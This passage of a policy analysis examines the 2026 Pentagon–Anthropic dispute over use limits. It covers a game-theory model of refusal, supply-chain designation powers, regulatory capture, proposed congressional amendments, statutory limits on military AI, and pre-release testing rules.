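The game changes if the state can buy from another developer. Suppose a rival's offer raises the state's payoff from a clash to 3. Insisting then gives the state a higher payoff than backing down, whether the developer holds (3 rather than 2) or concedes (4 rather than 3), so the developer no longer gains by committing first. The developer gets 1 if it holds and 2 if it concedes, so it concedes. The result is the same if the state's payoff from a clash is anything above 2, so the rival's model does not have to be as good as the developer's.

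The developer still refuses if refusing is worth more than 2 to it. Refusing might be worth 2.5 if conceding would drive away important researchers or if the company's leaders care strongly about the limit. The state then buys elsewhere and gets 3, and the developer keeps its limit and gets 2.5. This resembles how Google left Project Maven in 2018.

A penalty matters in this version because it makes refusing worth less to the developer. If the threat of designation takes 1 off the developer's 2.5, refusing is worth only 1.5, and the developer concedes. But if the developer refuses anyway, the state gains nothing in this game by carrying out the threat. Officials would need another reason to do so, such as anger, a wish to discourage other developers from refusing, or a real belief that the developer is dangerous.

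In February 2026, xAI agreed to the Pentagon's terms the day before Hegseth met Amodei, but moving the Pentagon's classified work off Claude took more than six months. Some contractors could switch more easily. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single AI vendor, according to Military Times' *Pentagon says it is labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk ‘effective immediately’* (2026). The Pentagon therefore probably had less to gain from a clash in the spring, with a war under way, than in the autumn.

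The game leaves out a lot. It has only one round, but the Pentagon buys from several developers year after year, and each developer watches how the Pentagon treats the others. It assumes each side knows the other's payoffs, but Hegseth may have misjudged how much Anthropic valued its limits. It also treats the state as one player, though Michael kept negotiating after Hegseth signed the designation.

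Courts can also change the payoffs after both sides have moved, as Judge Lin did when she blocked Trump's ban. The game doesn't include payoffs for the people with most at stake, such as civilians under surveillance or soldiers whose tools might fail, so an outcome that is stable for the two players could be bad for everyone else.

### What escalation puts at risk

Developers may drop their limits to stay eligible for government work, or accept limits that depend on the government's rules, as OpenAI did for autonomous weapons. Those rules can change. At a Senate hearing on May 19, Michael said the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating" and that he expected such policies to change more often than in the past (The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*). At the time, the Pentagon was asking to raise its autonomous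 warfare group's budget from $225 million to $55 billion in one year.

A supporter of the Pentagon would say that officials should be able to change their own policies, and that one developer's refusal makes little difference if the military can use another model. That is a good argument against relying on a single company's limits, but a weaker one against limits that most developers share, because the Pentagon would then have to give up the restricted use or argue for it publicly.

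The government may also lose its most capable supplier. Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, told Military Times that the designation looked like "massive overreach" that would hurt the military's ability to buy the best technology. NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry as the Pentagon Cracks Down* reported that Republicans in Congress were staying out of Trump's feud, though some did not want American competitiveness in AI to suffer.

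Lockheed's experience suggests that this loss can be small, and the leading developer changes often enough that a buyer with several suppliers will rarely be far behind. This doesn't apply when only one developer has a capability. Officials wanted Mythos for its hacking abilities while they were removing Claude, so they made exceptions to their own policy.

Government testing bodies could lose developers' cooperation if companies think test results will be used against them. Developers may be less willing to show unfinished work to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, after the department cited it to defend the June export order. But developers have promised testers more access since June, and fear of an order is one reason to cooperate. The quality of cooperation is more likely to suffer than access to models, because a company can provide a model on time without mentioning the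 weaknesses it already suspects.

Foreign governments may turn to other suppliers, as some commentators abroad urged after the June shutdown. For now they would usually get a weaker model. Michael put the American lead over China at six to twelve months, though he was speaking to senators about his own programmes. A ministry that mainly translates documents could easily accept a model a year behind. It would then depend on the new developer's safeguards, and Michael warned that Chinese companies copy American models and strip out the guardrails. A government that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards, but few have the staff to do this well.

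Rival states could respond to American restrictions with restrictions of their own. In July Beijing denounced a move to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the US defence bill, calling chip curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China responded to earlier chip controls by restricting exports of minerals that chipmakers need. This conflict is mostly about hardware and began years before the Anthropic dispute, so a settlement between Anthropic and the Pentagon would do little to ease it. A more direct risk to safety practice is that another government could cite the American example when ordering its own developers to remove limits on military use.

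### When developers use safety to get their way

Escalation can also give developers too much power. They might use safety claims to steer policy in their favour or to override elected officials.

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. A large developer might call for expensive mandatory tests because it can afford them and its smaller rivals cannot. If the tests cost $50 million a year, they would take about 0.1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its May run rate, but 5% of the revenue of a company with $1 billion in sales. Officials would struggle to tell whether the tests were necessary, since the developer knows more about its models than they do. David Sacks made essentially this complaint about Anthropic in 2025.

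Anthropic asks for rules that would bind its competitors, and it spends money to support candidates who favour them. But it also asked for a government power to block unsafe releases, and officials then used a cruder version of that power on Anthropic's own models. The two limits it set on the use of its models cost it sales and gave its rivals an opportunity. A reputation for caution may be worth more to Anthropic than the government's business, but a claim that helps a company can still be correct. Officials can have independent testers check self-serving claims.

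In its March statement, the Pentagon said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses of a critical capability. If a company is the only possible supplier, its refusal can override elected officials on a question that voters and Congress should decide, even if its motives are sincere. A refusal is closer to an ordinary business decision when there are several suppliers. The Pentagon's concern was therefore reasonable in February, when it depended on Claude, but its own buying had created that dependence.

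Developers would have much more power if they could refuse together, but competitors that agree on contract terms or on delaying their models risk breaking antitrust law. Senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). If an exemption let developers agree on use limits, the state could no longer turn to a rival, and its payoff from insisting would fall back towards 1. This would protect safety limits from competition, but it would also give a few companies a joint veto over military policy. An exemption for sharing test results would therefore be much easier to justify than one for contract terms.

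### Notice and a hearing

Under Section 3252, a supplier gets no warning. In June, George Whitesides, a California Democrat, proposed an amendment to the House defence bill that would require officials to notify an American supplier, give it an unclassified summary of their reasons, and allow it 30 days to respond (House Armed Services Committee, 2026).

The amendment would also bar officials from excluding a supplier under Section 3252 for declining to renegotiate a contract or rejecting the government's proposed terms. Officials would have to certify to Congress that they were not acting for either reason. If a national security threat were imminent, they could act first and notify Congress within three days, but the ban on punishing a refusal would still apply.

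In March, 30 more days might have been enough to finish a contract that Michael thought was nearly agreed. But Hegseth would have judged Anthropic's reply himself, and he had already announced his decision publicly. The main benefit of the extra time would probably have been a fuller written record for the courts.

The argument against giving notice is that a dangerous supplier could use the 30 days to do damage. The risk is smaller with American companies than with those under foreign control, but an American company can also have a spy on its staff. The exception for imminent threats covers that case, as long as officials do not use it routinely.

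A larger weakness is that the amendment changes only Section 3252. An official who wanted to punish a refusal could use FASCSA instead, whose notice rule did not stop Hegseth from acting at once. To close this gap, Congress would have to add the same ban to FASCSA and narrow its exception for urgent cases.

### Limiting designations to hostile suppliers

Many critics want Congress to reserve designations for suppliers that serve a hostile power. On March 5 a group of former officials, business leaders and others wrote to the heads of the two armed services committees to object to the use of Section 3252 against an American company. The letter appears in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026). According to Mediafax's *Experții în securitate apără Anthropic și cer Congresului să investigheze decizia Pentagonului*, about 30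 people signed it and asked Congress for clear rules to prevent such use. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members include Nvidia and Google, made a similar request to Hegseth on March 4.

This limit would have prevented the designation of Anthropic unless officials could show that the company was hostile. It fits the original purpose of Section 3252, and Judge Henderson's dissent shows that FASCSA can be read more narrowly too. But a friendly supplier can still be dangerous. Its security may be poor, or its model may accidentally refuse an order in combat. Officials need a way to keep such a product off military systems.

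The Pentagon can already reject a product that fails its tests and buy another. A designation also stops other contractors from using the supplier, which makes sense if the product might be sabotaged, but much less sense if the Pentagon only dislikes a contract term. Congress could therefore require evidence of hostility or of a specific security fault before officials extend an exclusion to contractors.

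In March, Representative Sam Liccardo proposed a more limited amendment to the Defense Production Act, which would have forbidden agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to let their high-risk technology be used in ways that could harm Americans. The House Financial Services Committee rejected it by 25 votes to 16, along party lines (Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026)). French Hill, the committee's Republican chairman, argued that the act is about managing scarcity and that Congress should be careful not to weaken government authority. He added that somebody will always object to some uses of defence purchases, and that this does not make the government's actions punitive.

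### Use limits written into law

Congress could also set the limits itself rather than leave them to either side. The Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons and military AI in the defence bill it finished drafting on June 10. The Republican majority accepted the rules, which are based largely on a proposal by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

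The bill would require people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Operators would need to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would have to test weapons under realistic conditions and keep a database of failures and near misses. The bill would also prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

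These rules would apply whichever developer supplied the model, and a defence secretary could not change them by memo. They also address Hegseth's objection, since elected legislators would set the limits. Their weakness is how much they allow. The bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and its phrase about human judgment comes from an existing Pentagon directive that never clearly defined it. Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons was stricter.

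The bill's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic proposals, and a vague rule would do little to address Amodei's objection about purchased data. Enforcement is also uncertain because the bill gives much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon wanted to cut by two-thirds.

### Agreed testing before release

Testing rules agreed in advance would be most useful in disputes like the one in June. Anthropic's proposed scale for jailbreaks is a start, but officials and developers would also have to agree what score justifies a withdrawal. The voluntary process in Trump's June order does not set that threshold.

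A binding system would need published criteria, a deadline for the testers and a way to appeal. It should also let officials reopen a case when someone finds a new flaw, because no test finds everything and developers would otherwise treat a pass as permission to ignore later warnings. Even such a system would not have prevented the Pentagon's designation, since that dispute was not about whether a model was safe to release.

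Some proposals would give the government stronger powers without the same protections. According to Law360, the bipartisan "kill switch" bill would let Homeland Security shut down dangerous systems, and its sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, also wants the government to be able to stop the release of catastrophically risky models. Such a power could stop a disaster, but without clear criteria it could also give the government another threat to use in a contract dispute.

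### The bills in December 2026

By December 1 Congress had not passed any of these restraints.

| Proposal | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Annual defence bill | Could carry limits on military AI and new chip controls | Passed the House; stalled in the Senate while staff negotiate |
| Whitesides amendment | Notice, 30 days to respond, no exclusion for refusing terms | Not law; depends on the final defence bill |
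| Liccardo amendment | No blacklisting of companies that refuse harmful uses | Rejected in committee in March |
| S. 5601 | Security reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers | Introduced on September 29 and sent to committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Wider incident reporting, and audits of AI that helps build AI | Sponsor rewriting it |
| "Kill switch" bill | Homeland Security could shut down dangerous systems | Introduced in July |

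The defence bill is the most likely to pass, because Congress normally passes one every year. The House narrowly approved its version on July 22. A Senate motion to begin debate failed on July 14, with 50 votes in favour and 46 against, because it needed 60. The Senate has not returned to its bill since, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Committee staff from both chambers were working on a compromise in November. If Congress does not finish by January 3, 2027, both versions expire.

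The main obstacle to the defence policy bill is the size of the defence budget, followed by the conflict with Iran, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The late push on AI has mostly concerned chip sales to China. Lau and colleagues report that the leaders of both parties in the House support adding chip restrictions to the final bill. The House version would create a programme to track AI incidents across the Pentagon (MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). This programme overlaps with the Senate's proposed database and should be easier to agree on than limits on AI use.

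S. 5601, a bill from Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, would require a developer to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours about anything that poses an acute national security risk. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, it would cover suppliers that have Pentagon contracts worth at least $100 million in total and either have spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that has. The rule could reveal problems sooner. But the reports would go to the department that designated Anthropic, and the bill would work better if it also limited how officials could use them in a contract dispute.

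Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January. Reed, who co-wrote the Senate's rules on military AI, is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, so those rules have a good chance of returning if this year's bill expires. Whitesides co-chairs a new cross-party House caucus on AI safety. But Democrats will have about 56 seats in the Senate, too few to end debate on a bill without Republican votes and far short of the two-thirds needed to override a Trump veto.
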